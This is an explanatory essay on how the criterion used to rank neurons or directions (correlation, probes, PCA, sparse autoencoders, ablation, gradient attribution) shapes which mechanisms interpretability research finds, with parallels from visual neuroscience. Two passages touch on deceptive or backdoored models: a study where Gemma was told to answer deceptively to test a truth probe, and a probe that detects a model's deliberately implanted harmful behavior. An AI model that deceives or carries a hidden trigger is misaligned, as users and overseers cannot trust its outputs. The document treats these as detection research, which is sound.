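# How the criterion used to search for features decides which mechanisms interpretability finds

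## Neurons, features and tuning curves

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, using the numbers inside a network as well as the outputs themselves. A large language model has too many internal units to examine one by one, so researchers score every unit and study the highest-scoring ones. This score, the selection criterion, may measure a unit's correlation with a known quantity, how much of the variation in activity it accounts for, its sparsity, or its effect on the output. Researchers will probably never study a unit that scores badly.

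Suppose a researcher wants to know how a language model represents number. The researcher gives the model the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 40, records how strongly each unit responds, and computes the correlation between response and number. The researcher then studies the thirty units with the strongest correlations more closely. In each of them, the response either only rises or only falls as the number grows, so the researcher concludes that the model has a monotonic code for number.

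The conclusion may be right, but this search could hardly have produced another one. Correlation measures how closely the responses follow a straight line. Suppose a unit responds most to 20 and progressively less to numbers on either side. Its response rises from 1 to 20 and falls from 20 to 40, so the two halves cancel and the correlation is near zero, however reliable the unit is. It ranks far down the list, below units whose responses rise only weakly and noisily. Even if the model contained a thousand such units, the thirty plots would look the same. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) ran this search on 17 language models. When they changed the score, they found units with a peak inside the range in every model.

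### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. The list starts as a representation of the token alone. Each layer uses the list to compute an update, then adds the update to the list. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the starting list plus all the updates added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

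A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward block, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately. The MLP converts the residual stream into a much longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, such as one that sets negative values to zero, and converts the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. An activation is the value a neuron takes on a given token, or the list of values for a whole set of units. In animal research, a neuron is a nerve cell, and its response is usually its firing rate.

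Researchers can also study directions, which are fixed sets of weights over many units. The strength of the activity along a direction is the sum of each unit's activation multiplied by its weight. Single neurons have a special status in the MLP because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Nothing comparable singles out individual entries of the residual stream, so a property of the input can be represented along any direction there. Because there are infinitely many possible directions, a search among them depends on its criterion even more than a search among neurons does.

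A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the fact that a text is in French. Researchers also use the word for the neuron or direction that they take to represent the property. But Barez and colleagues reserve it for structures that both predict a concept and influence the behavior associated with it. Ranking structures by their correlation with a concept can establish only that they predict it.

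A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which two yes-or-no features share one number. The first feature adds one to the number and the second subtracts one, so the sign shows which feature is present. The code fails only when both occur at once, because the number is then zero, as if neither were present. This seldom happens if both features are rare. Many features are absent from most text, so a network may be able to tolerate such collisions.

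Neurons of this sort can also arise without superposition. Two features can have perpendicular directions, which don't overlap, and still affect the same two neurons if those directions run diagonally between the neurons' axes. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap of directions, not by the behavior of single neurons. Barez and colleagues regard superposition in large language models as unproven. Whatever the cause, a ranking of single neurons can miss a feature that the network represents well but spreads thinly across many neurons.

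### Tuning curves

A tuning curve shows how a unit's average response varies with some quantity. The term comes from neuroscience, and Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, compare a tuned cell to a radio set to one station. Their classic example comes from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who showed cats edges at various angles and found that the angle systematically changed the firing of many cells in the visual cortex. Such a cell fires most at one angle and less as the edge turns away from it. To draw a tuning curve for a language model, a researcher varies the quantity in the prompt and plots the unit's average activation at each value.

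A monotonic curve only rises or only falls, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer rises with temperature. A bell-shaped curve has one peak inside the range. Comfort in a room, for example, increases as a cold room warms and decreases once it gets hot. A multi-peaked curve has several separate peaks, like traffic on a commuter road, which peaks in the morning and evening. Over a working week, the traffic curve is also periodic because the same two peaks repeat every day. A neuron that responded to every multiple of ten would have a periodic curve over the numbers. If the curve is flat, the neuron is not tuned to the quantity, and its average response carries no information about it.

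The shape of a tuning curve also limits what we can infer from a single response. On the slope of a monotonic curve, each level of response corresponds to one value. A bell-shaped curve has two slopes, so a cell that prefers vertical edges may respond equally to edges that lean ten degrees left and ten degrees right. Kriegeskorte and Wei note that it can take several neurons to resolve the ambiguity. But a strong response from a bell-shaped neuron places the value near the peak. Many monotonic curves flatten out at the top, and a strong response there fits a wide range of values, as *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task* (2015) explains. Neither shape is simply the better code, and a network could in principle have both.

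Real curves are noisy and seldom fit one class exactly, so classifying them requires a threshold. Two of the three measures in *A non-monotonic code for event probability in the human brain* (2025) are examples. One treats a peak as interior if it lies at least a fifth of the range away from both ends. The other compares the net change between the two ends of the curve with the gap between its highest and lowest points. These amounts are equal for a curve that only rises, while the net change is zero for a symmetrical bell. The second measure can miss some non-monotonic curves, because a curve that wobbles on its way up can still have its lowest point at one end and its highest at the other.

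### Methods for finding and testing features

A linear probe is a linear model that researchers train to predict a known quantity from a network's activations. They fit one weight per unit on labeled examples, then score the probe's predictions on examples not used in the fitting. Because a probe with many weights can succeed by memorizing, careful researchers also train a second probe on random labels and report how much better the real one does.

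Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. A feature that changes the activations only slightly tends to come late in that order, and features whose directions are not at right angles cannot each match a separate component.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a large dictionary of directions, with only a few active at once. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million dictionary entries, but about 65 percent of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. On an average token, fewer than 300 entries were active, and the rebuilt activations accounted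 for at least 65 percent of the variance in the originals. One entry responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

Unlike the three methods so far, ablation changes the network. The researcher replaces a unit's activation with zero or an average, runs the rest of the computation, and compares the new output with the original.

Testing every unit by ablation takes a separate run for each, so for large searches researchers often use an attribution score instead, which estimates how much a unit affects a chosen output. The estimate usually comes from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when the unit's activation changes slightly. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all units. The estimate can be inaccurate when the output doesn't change in proportion to the activation, or when units interact.

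### Present, prominent or used

A search can establish that information about a quantity is present somewhere in the activations, that this information makes up a large part of the activity, or that the network uses it, so that the output would change if the information were removed. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim. The lowest is that some decoder does better than guessing, and the highest is an account of the computation that predicts behavior in new cases. Reading a feature's value, identifying its direction and showing that behavior depends on it are separate levels, and each needs its own evidence.

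Probes test whether information is present in a model's activations. A high score on held-out data, well above the score for random labels, is good evidence that a weighted sum of activations can recover the information. A low score does not show that the information is absent, because a different kind of readout might recover it. In the example of two rare features on one number, the best linear readout recovers only half of the variation in each feature, while a readout that treats positive and negative values separately recovers nearly all of it. Correlation with single neurons, the criterion in the number search, is narrower still, because it requires a straight-line relation between the feature and one neuron.

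PCA measures a component's prominence by its share of the total variation, and the 65 percent figure for the sparse autoencoders is the same kind of measure. A component can have a large share without being used, because activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The same problem arises in neuroscience, where *How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations* (2006) criticizes the theory that sensory neurons simply maximize information, because the theory ignores whether or how the animal will use that information.

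Showing that a model uses a feature requires intervening on the feature. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a linear probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer deceptively whether each was true or false, and used a sparse autoencoder to break its activations down into 16,384 features. They then ranked the features once by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights and once by an attribution score for the model's answer. The two top-200 lists shared 22 features, compared with the two or three expected by chance.

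Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer on 13 percent of the statements, and ablating 54 changed it on 27 percent. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6 percent of answers, and ablating random features changed 1 percent. Ablating the shared features took away only 5.7 percent of the size of the residual stream on average.

Part of this result follows from the design, because the attribution score had already picked the shared features for their influence on the answer. The weak effect of the probe-only features is more informative, but the gap narrowed to 12 percent against 8.5 percent when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the statements and ablated them on the other. Nearly all the changed answers went from "true" to "false", so they were not more truthful. The result comes from one probe in one model,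 and the size of the gap may well differ in others.

For some purposes, it is enough to know that a model contains certain information. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for a model with a deliberately implanted harmful behavior. The probe separated the inputs that triggered the behavior from other inputs almost perfectly, and it can serve as an alarm whether or not the model relies on the direction it found. A claim about mechanism also requires evidence that the model uses the information, and a negative result from ablation is hard to interpret. If the output stays the same after ablation, the model may not use the information, or it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

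## What each selection criterion can detect in principle

Three invented units show how far the criteria can disagree. Suppose a quantity takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally often. Unit A is monotonic, with responses 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 to those values. Unit B is bell-shaped, with responses 0, 1, 2, 1, 0. Unit C has two peaks, with responses 0, 2, 0, 2, 0. The network's output is 2B + C, which equals 0, 4, 4, 4, 0. The output therefore indicates whether the quantity lies away from the ends of its range, and A does not contribute to it.

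| Score | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear correlation with the quantity | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| R² of a quadratic fit | 1 | 0.92 | 0.24 | A |
| Mutual information (bits) | 2.32 | 1.52 | 0.97 | A |
| Variance | 2 | 0.56 | 0.96 | A |
| Share of values at which the unit is silent | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | C |
| Mean output change on zeroing the unit | 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | B |

A researcher with time for only one unit would study A under four of these scores, although the output doesn't depend on it.

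### Correlation and probe weights

The Pearson correlation between a quantity x and an activation a is their covariance divided by both standard deviations:

r = mean[(x − x̄)(a − ā)] / (sd(x) · sd(a))

Here x̄ and ā are the averages of x and a. For the values 1 to 5, the deviations x − x̄ are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Multiplying them by B's responses gives 0, −1, 0, 1 and 0, which sum to zero. Subtracting B's average first doesn't change this sum, because the deviations of x sum to zero. The sum is also zero for any response curve that is symmetric about the center of the range, provided that values equally far from the center are equally common, because each product on the left cancels one on the right. C scores zero for this reason, and so would a U-shaped unit.

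The cancellation is exact only under those conditions. If B's peak moves from 3 to 2, so that the responses are 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, the correlation becomes −0.76, because most of the curve now lies on the falling side. If the peak stays at 3 but the researcher tests only the values 1 to 3, B responds 0, 1, 2 and the correlation is 1. Wu and colleagues write that a linear criterion cannot rank a curve with an interior peak highly, which is true when the peak is centered but not in general.

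The next step can still exclude a neuron with an off-center peak. Wu and colleagues call a neuron bell-shaped if a quadratic curve raises the R² by more than 0.15 over a straight line and the fitted curve has its maximum inside the range. The shifted version of B gains only 0.10, so it would not count as bell-shaped, whereas the centered version gains 0.92. A narrow peak has a low correlation wherever it lies. For a unit that responds to a single number out of forty, the correlation is at most 0.27 in absolute value, and only when that number is the first or last.

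A linear probe combines many units:

x̂ = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

Training sets the constant b and the weights w to minimize the squared error of the prediction x̂, often with a penalty on large weights. With A, B and C as inputs, the best probe is 1 + A, so ranking units by the size of their weights agrees with ranking them by correlation. The two rankings can differ in other cases because a unit's probe weight depends on which other units are available.

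If five bell-shaped units each respond with 1 to a different value from 1 to 5 and with 0 to the others, a linear probe can read the value from them without error. The smallest weights that do this are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, added to a constant of 3. Ranking the units by absolute weight puts the outer two first and the middle one last, even though all five are equally reliable and differ only in where they peak. The probe's accuracy therefore reveals a population that single-unit correlations partly miss, but its weights are a poor guide to the individual units.

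The choice of penalty also affects which units a probe selects. If two units are copies of each other, a penalty on squared weights (L2) divides the weight evenly between them, while a penalty on absolute weights (L1) does not favor an even split and tends to give many units zero weight. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compared L1 selection with ranking neurons by how well each one alone separated human from machine-written text. The two methods chose largely different neurons. For text from four of the language models, L1 selected 58 to 74 neurons, and a probe restricted to them lost at most 0.11 percentage points of performance. The single-neuron ranking selected 238 to 784, and a probe restricted to those lost 0.52 to 6.90 points. Many of the neurons that scored well individually were presumably redundant, so a compact probe does not need them,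 but they still matter for finding which neurons respond to the property.

For a yes-or-no property, a simpler score is the difference between a neuron's average activation when the property is present and when it is absent. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) ranks neurons by this difference, which requires no probe. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues used it as a first filter to save computation, keeping only the neurons with the largest differences. They then trained probes restricted to a few of the remaining neurons, using an algorithm that provably finds the best small set. That guarantee covers only the neurons that passed the filter.

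A linear score can miss a feature under one label and detect it under another. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the mean correlation coefficient, which finds the best-correlated feature for each concept and averages those correlations. They split sentiment into three yes-or-no labels for positive, neutral and negative text. A feature that peaks at neutral would have no correlation with a scale running from negative to positive, but it can correlate strongly with the neutral label. Similarly, B has a correlation of 0 with the quantity and 0.80 with the label "the quantity is 3". The researcher has to know which label to try. Spike-triggered averaging, a method for analysing recordings of nerve cells, has a limit similar to that of a linear score, because stimuli on opposite sides of the average can cancel.

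### Criteria that allow other shapes

A quadratic fit adds one parameter to the straight line:

â = b₀ + b₁x + b₂x²  
R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of a from its average)

The fit can bend only once, so it captures almost all of B's curve and little of C's. It would do even worse on a unit with many evenly spaced peaks. A polynomial with more terms can follow more peaks, but with five values, a fourth-degree polynomial fits any set of average responses exactly, so the quality of its fit can't distinguish one shape from another.

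Analysis of variance (ANOVA) drops the curve altogether. It compares the differences between the average responses at different values with the scatter of responses at the same value. For k values with n trials each:

F = [n · Σ(mᵥ − m)² / (k − 1)] / [Σ(a − mᵥ)² / (nk − k)]

The average response at value v is mᵥ, and m is the overall average. The numerator sums over values, and the denominator sums over all trials. The test assumes independent trials with roughly equal, bell-shaped noise. If A, B and C each had noise with a variance of 1 and the researcher recorded ten trials per value, the average F would be about 27 for A, 8 for B and 14 for C. All three would easily pass a test at the 1 percent level.

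ANOVA ignores the order of the values, so shuffling the labels 1 to 5 leaves F unchanged. It can therefore detect units whose responses peak at any value, or at several. But a smooth bell-shaped curve and an erratic response to a few unrelated numbers can have the same F, so a claim about tuning also requires examining the curve. ANOVA also misses units whose average response stays constant across values while its variability changes.

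Mutual information detects that kind of dependence as well. It measures how much uncertainty about the quantity a response removes:

I(x; a) = Σ p(x, a) · log₂[p(x, a) / (p(x) · p(a))]

If x and a are independent, p(x, a) equals p(x) · p(a) and the sum is zero. Five equally likely values have log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of uncertainty. A's response removes all of it. B's response of 1 could mean 2 or 4 and its response of 0 could mean 1 or 5, so it conveys 1.52 bits. C has only two levels and conveys 0.97 bits. Spatial information, a score common in place-cell research, applies the same idea to an animal's location.

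The information a neuron conveys about a quantity depends on how often each value of that quantity occurs, as Kriegeskorte and Wei point out, so the same neuron can rank differently in two data sets. The probabilities are also hard to estimate from limited data. Researchers usually sort responses into bins, and chance unevenness in the bin counts looks like information. With five bins, five values and 40 trials, a neuron unrelated to the quantity appears to convey about 0.3 bits on average.

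### Variance and sparsity

The criteria so far need to know the quantity. Variance needs only the activations. A unit's variance is the average squared deviation from its mean, and principal component analysis extends the idea to directions. It looks for the weights w, with squares summing to 1, that maximize

variance along w = wᵀΣw

where Σ is the table of variances and covariances of all the units.

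The first principal component of the three units is A alone and accounts for 57 percent of the total variance. The second is mostly C with some B and accounts for 29 percent. Neither matches the direction 2B + C that determines the output. Using PCA to find features in effect assumes that directions with more variance are more interesting, but variance depends on the units of measurement. If B's responses double to 0, 2, 4, 2, 0 and its weight in the output falls from 2 to 1, the network computes the same output, but B's variance rises from 0.56 to 2.24 and becomes the largest of the three. Correlation, mutual information and the effect of zeroing B stay the same. Dividing each unit by its standard deviation before PCA removes this dependence on scale, but it also gives nearly silent, noisy units the same weight as the rest.

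Sparsity is the share of inputs on which a unit is silent. By that measure C comes first. A unit that is always silent would beat it, so sparsity is useful only together with some requirement that the unit carry information. A sparse autoencoder supplies one in its training objective:

minimize Σ ‖h − Dz‖² + λ · R(z), with z = g(Wᵀh + b)

The vector h holds the network's activations. The function g turns a linear readout of h into z, the strengths of the dictionary entries, and multiplying z by the dictionary D gives a reconstruction of h. The first term is the reconstruction error, R(z) penalizes activity in the dictionary, and λ sets the weight of that penalty relative to the error.

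*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that the choice of g determines which features an autoencoder can isolate. ReLU sets negative readouts to zero and is usually paired with a penalty on the sum of the strengths. JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero and is paired with a penalty on the number of active entries. In both, an entry is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a feature only if such a boundary separates that feature from the others. TopK keeps the k largest readouts and needs no penalty. It can isolate some features that no flat boundary separates, as long as they point at different angles, but it uses k entries for every input, which suits features that all need the same number of dimensions. But language models appear to have both simple directions, such as one for truth, and features such as the days of the week,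 which lie on a circle and need two dimensions.

The penalty can change the apparent shape of a tuning curve. Suppose a dictionary has three entries at right angles whose true strengths are the responses of A, B and C, and the penalty is twice the sum of the fitted strengths. Minimizing (a − z)² + 2z for each entry, where a is the true strength and z is the fitted one, gives z = a − 1, or zero if that is negative. B's responses of 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 become 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, so a broad bell-shaped curve looks like a detector for the number 3.

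If the dictionary has a fourth entry, it need not contain the three units. The five values produce five activation patterns across A, B and C, one of which is all zeros. A dictionary with one entry for each of the other four patterns reconstructs all five exactly and has 0.8 entries active on average, against 1.8 for a dictionary of A, B and C. It also has the lower sum of strengths if all entries have length 1. Four detectors for single values therefore score better on the objective than the three units that the network contains, and real autoencoders have many spare entries. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes dictionaries in which a fixed group of entries together spans all the values of a concept from dictionaries in which each entry marks one point among them, as these four detectors do.

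### Effect on the output

Ablation measures what the output M loses without a unit:

effect = M(a) − M(0)

where a is the unit's activation and everything else upstream stays as it was. With the output 2B + C, zeroing B lowers the output by 0, 2, 4, 2 and 0, an average of 1.6. Zeroing C lowers it by 0.8 on average, and zeroing A changes nothing. The shape of the tuning curve is irrelevant, so this criterion can find units that no one would have thought to correlate with anything.

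Details of the procedure still affect the score. Some researchers replace the activation with its average instead of zero, since the unit may rarely take the value zero. In the example, replacing B with its average of 0.8 lowers the output at some values of B and raises it at others, and the changes average to zero. Averaging their absolute sizes gives 1.28 for B and 0.96 for C. B still scores higher than C, but the gap is much smaller than when zero is the replacement.

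The choice of output matters more. If the researcher had measured an output equal to A, A would have been the only unit with an effect. A ranking by ablation applies only to the output and inputs tested, and it can miss a unit whose function another unit duplicates. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated individual neurons that responded to facts about people, the model's answers changed very little. They could not tell whether other neurons compensated for the loss or the ablated neurons merely responded to facts computed earlier.

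To avoid one run per unit, researchers estimate the effect from the gradient:

effect ≈ a · ∂M/∂a

This estimate is the gradient times the activation. Wu and colleagues average its absolute value over inputs so that positive and negative effects don't cancel. For the output 2B + C, the gradients are 2 for B, 1 for C and 0 for A, and the estimate is exact because the output is linear in each unit.

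Now suppose the network squares 2B + C. When the quantity is 3, B is 2 and C is 0, so the output is 16 and zeroing B removes all of it. The gradient at that point is also 16, and multiplying it by B's activation gives an estimate of 32, twice the true effect. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyze this error for the general case in which a researcher changes an activation by any amount δ:

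M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term on the right is the gradient estimate. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes, and the term containing it is usually the largest part of the estimate's error. In the squared example, that term equals 16 and corrects the estimate exactly.

Zhang and Wang tested models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The relevant curvature was that of the whole network after the unit, which was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Corrections based on the neuron alone made the estimates worse. They propose computing the Hessian term for units where it is large compared with the gradient estimate, which takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass.

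This correction does not help when the output is flat. Suppose the network caps 2B + C at 3. At the values 2, 3 and 4 the sum is 4, so a slight change in B or C leaves the output at 3. The gradient estimate for B and the Hessian term are therefore both 0, even though zeroing B lowers the output by 1 on average. *AtP* (2024) reports false negatives of this kind in saturated attention, and others where a unit's positive and negative effects nearly cancel. A high gradient score is thus a good reason to run a real ablation, but a low one is weak grounds for dismissing a unit. Distributed alignment search learns a direction by intervening on it, rather than ranking existing units.

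Causal scores can also limit what we can conclude from correlational ones. Mueller and colleagues found that most of their sparse autoencoder features predicted only one concept, but changing the top feature for a concept often affected other concepts too. This was an easy test, since their sentences had only four labeled concepts.

### The cost of flexible criteria

A more flexible criterion can detect bell-shaped units that a straight-line search misses, but it also fits noise better. If a unit outputs only random noise and is recorded once at each of the five values, a straight line will explain 25 percent of its variance on average and a quadratic 50 percent, while a fourth-degree polynomial will explain all of it. For normally distributed noise, the expected R² is the number of fitted terms, excluding the constant, divided by one less than the number of observations. More observations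 lower the expected R² for every curve, but it remains higher for more flexible curves.

Searching over many units makes this worse, even with a straight line. The correlation between 40 numbers and a random unit is typically around 0.16 in size. Among 10,000 random units, the largest correlation is close to 0.6, which would look like a real relationship on a plot.

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues showed in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) how selecting and testing on the same data can distort brain imaging results. They used all the data to select small volumes of brain tissue whose activity differed between experimental conditions. They then split the data into a training half and a test half, and trained a classifier to tell which task a person was doing. Accuracy exceeded 90 percent, where guessing gives 50, even when they replaced the recordings with random numbers.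 The test half was not independent because it had already influenced the selection. When they selected on separate data, accuracy fell to chance for both the random numbers and the task in the real recordings, but the classifier could still identify the kind of object a person was viewing about 75 percent of the time.

The same inflation occurs in language models. Wu and colleagues measured how well single neurons separated one concept from others, in standard deviations. In a representative model, the separation was about 6 on the data used to choose the neurons but about 2 on held-out data, where several concepts fell below the level for invented pseudo-concepts. The shape of a tuning curve, like its strength, needs to be measured on held-out data. If a researcher picks each unit's preferred value and then plots the same responses around it, the curve will peak there even if the responses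 are noise.

Held-out data make a flexible criterion usable. The researcher fits the curve on one part of the data and computes R² on the other, where extra parameters don't automatically raise R² and can lower it. Wu and colleagues used a held-out quadratic fit to look for bell-shaped neurons. Splitting the data reduces sensitivity somewhat, and the two parts must differ in whatever the claim should generalize over. If the same sentence appears in both parts with trivial changes, the test is hardly independent.

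A second safeguard is to correct for the number of tests. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, ranked 2,304 neurons of TabPFN, a model for tabular data, by mutual information with medical diagnoses. They combined the rank with a measure of how specific each neuron was to one diagnosis, and multiplied the resulting p-values by twice the number of neuron-diagnosis pairs. The best neuron was significant in two of four prediction tasks. In another task, the chosen neuron had the highest mutual information but a corrected p-value of 1.00. This is partly because the p-value for a top rank, 1 in 2,304, can never remain significant after the multiplication, so specificity alone decides the outcome. Corrections this strict guard against false positives but will also discard some real units.

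*On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) re-examined a report that a network trained to recognize objects had developed number-selective units. The original search used images of dots in three visual styles, with seven images for each combination of number and style. It kept units for which ANOVA found a significant effect of number but no significant effect of style and no significant interaction between them. This selected 9.6 percent of 37,632 units. The share fell to about 2 percent with 20 images per combination and to zero with 80. In an untrained network, the original procedure selected 12.8 percent of units, and the averaged tuning curves of those units had peaks like those of nerve cells in monkeys.

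Zhang and Wu conclude that the original sample was too small for so many units. The untrained network is strong evidence that training on objects did not create the effect, but sample size alone does not fully explain it. If its assumptions hold, a test at the 1 percent level passes about 1 percent of untuned units whatever the sample size, far below 9.6 percent. A more likely cause is the requirement that style have no significant effect. With few images, a unit that responds partly to style can pass because the test is too weak to detect the dependence. With more images, the test detects it and excludes the unit. A criterion that treats "no significant effect" as "no effect" therefore becomes stricter as the sample grows.

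Held-out data would not have prevented this, since a unit that responds to the area covered by the dots does so in new images too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a probe on a randomly initialized BERT model classified the sentiment of film reviews better than chance in cross-validation, which tests on held-out examples. A random network still passes on some information about which words are in its input. Repeating the whole search on a network with random weights shows how much of a result depends on training. Held-out data also doesn't correct the restriction to one shape, because correlation would select A rather than B in every new sample.

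### Distances in monotonic and bell-shaped populations

Researchers can also compare whole populations, by asking how far apart the network places two values. If f(x) is the list of all units' average responses to x, the distance is

d(x, y) = ‖f(x) − f(y)‖

the square root of the summed squared differences. When noise is equal in all directions, a larger distance means that the two values are easier to tell apart. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that monotonic and bell-shaped populations produce different patterns of distance.

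A simple monotonic population for the values 1 to 5 has four units that switch from 0 to 1 at successive thresholds. None is active at 1, one is active at 2, and all four are active at 5. The number of units that differ between two values equals the number of steps between them, so the Euclidean distance is the square root of that number. Values one, two, three and four steps apart have distances of 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2. If the units rise gradually instead of switching, the distance first grows in proportion to the difference between the values and then as its square root. In both cases, the ends of the range are farthest apart.

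One bell-shaped population consists of the five units from the probe example, each active at one value. Any two values then differ in exactly two units, so every distance is 1.41, and 1 is as far from 2 as it is from 5. With wider bells, nearby values share some active units and lie closer together, but the distance stops growing once two values share none. If the population has no units for the ends of the range, the ends can even be closer to each other than to their neighbors. With only the units for 2, 3 and 4, both 1 and 5 leave every unit silent, and their distance is zero. Kriegeskorte and Wei suggest that the extremes of such a scale might look similar to an observer. B and C are also both silent at 1 and at 5, so no readout of those two units can distinguish the ends.

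These patterns affect what PCA finds. The four-unit monotonic population and the five-unit bell-shaped one have the same total variance, and a linear probe can read the value perfectly from either. In the monotonic population, the first component accounts for 65 percent of the variance, while in the bell-shaped one, four components account for 25 percent each. A search for a dominant direction would find the monotonic code and might dismiss the other as noise. For a circular quantity such as the angle of an edge, Kriegeskorte and Wei find that wide tuning curves concentrate most of the variance in two components, while narrow curves spread it over many.

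However, distances do not determine the tuning curves of individual units. We can replace A and B with two new units, (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2. This rotates the responses, so every distance stays the same. But the new units respond in proportion to 0, 2, 4, 4, 4 and 0, 0, 0, 2, 4. Neither has an interior peak, and both have a correlation of 0.88 with the quantity, whereas A's correlation was 1 and B's was 0.

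## How statistical tests shaped the cells found in animal recordings

Neuroscientists choose which cells to report using much the same criteria as interpretability researchers use for features. They have used averages, covariances and mutual information to study vision, ANOVA to find cells tuned to number, and correlation to find cells tuned to running speed. The choice of criterion explains some of the disagreements between their studies, though less than one might expect for number-tuned cells.

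### Receptive fields in visual cortex

A visual neuron's receptive field is the region of the scene that affects its firing. The term often also includes the pattern of light and dark within that region that drives the neuron. Even a 30-by-30-pixel image has 900 brightness values, so nobody can test every combination. Researchers instead show many random patterns and estimate the receptive field from the neuron's spikes, or electrical pulses.

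The simplest way to do this is the spike-triggered average. The researcher first subtracts the average pattern from every pattern shown, so that positive values mean brighter than usual and negative values mean darker. The next step is to average the patterns that came just before a spike, counting a pattern twice if two spikes followed it:

STA = Σ s · n(s) / Σ n(s)

Here, s is a pattern and n(s) is the number of spikes that followed it. Suppose a cell fires when the left side of its receptive field is bright and the right side is dark. Such patterns are more common before spikes than in general, so the average is bright on the left and dark on the right. Pixels that don't affect the cell are bright as often as dark and average out to zero. The method therefore suits the simple cells of the primary visual cortex (V1), which respond to a particular arrangement of light and dark.

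V1 also has complex cells. A complex cell responds to edges at a certain angle, but it fires just as much when light and dark are swapped. Suppose the match between the pattern and the edge takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often, with negative values for reversed contrast, and the cell fires 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4 spikes. Weighting each value by its spike count gives −8 − 1 + 0 + 1 + 8 = 0. Each pattern cancels its reverse, so in a real recording only noise remains. A researcher who kept only the cells with a clear spike-triggered average would throw out the complex cells, even if they fired strongly.

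Spike-triggered covariance compares the spread of the patterns instead of their mean. In the example, the match has a variance of 2 over all patterns but 3.4 over the patterns that preceded spikes, because most spikes follow a strong match of either sign. For whole images, the researcher computes

ΔC = C(before spikes) − C(all patterns)

where each C is a table of the variances and covariances of the pixels. The eigenvectors of ΔC are the directions along which the spread changes, much as the components in PCA are directions of large total variance. If the patterns are Gaussian noise, the number of nonzero eigenvalues equals the number of directions that affect the cell, as Sharpee, Rust and Bialek (2004), in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, explain. The eigenvectors then give those directions after a correction for correlations between pixels. With a limited number of spikes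 no eigenvalue is exactly zero, so the researcher still needs a threshold.

Neither method keeps its guarantee when the stimuli are photographs, because brightness in natural scenes is not Gaussian. Sharpee and colleagues demonstrated this on simulated neurons whose true filters they knew. When they showed a simulated simple cell patches of photographs, its spike-triggered average was smeared because neighboring pixels tend to be similarly bright. The standard correction for this made the average worse in a different way, leaving an overlap of only 0.14 with the true filter, where 1 would be a perfect match. More data would not have helped, because they had computed the average without noise.

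Their alternative, maximally informative dimensions, applies mutual information to directions. The researcher picks a candidate direction v and measures how strongly each image matches it. This gives two histograms of the match x, one for all images and one for the images that preceded a spike. The score is the information that a spike conveys about the match:

I(v) = Σ p(x | spike) · log₂[p(x | spike) / p(x)]

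An algorithm then adjusts v to raise the score until it stops improving. For the complex cell in the example, p(x) is 0.2 for all five values, while p(x | spike) is 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4. The score is 0.6 bits, even though the average is zero. If the pixels were uncorrelated, a direction unrelated to the cell would give two identical histograms and a score of zero. For the simulated simple cell, the best direction had an overlap of 0.92 with the true filter after about 50,000 spikes.

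Sharpee and colleagues also simulated a complex cell that had two filters and fired when the match with either one was strongly positive or strongly negative. The best single direction captured about 60 percent of the information per spike, but a random direction had a good chance of doing as well in natural scenes because their pixels are so strongly correlated. Two directions together captured about 90 percent, roughly as much as the true filters, and were a rotated version of them. The method identifies the plane that the filters span but not which two directions within it the simulation used, an ambiguity like that of the rotated units A and B.

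In another simulation, the researchers played recordings of English and Russian prose to the same model of an auditory neuron. The spike-triggered averages differed between the two languages, but the most informative directions were almost identical. An apparent difference in tuning between two experiments can therefore come entirely from the stimuli.

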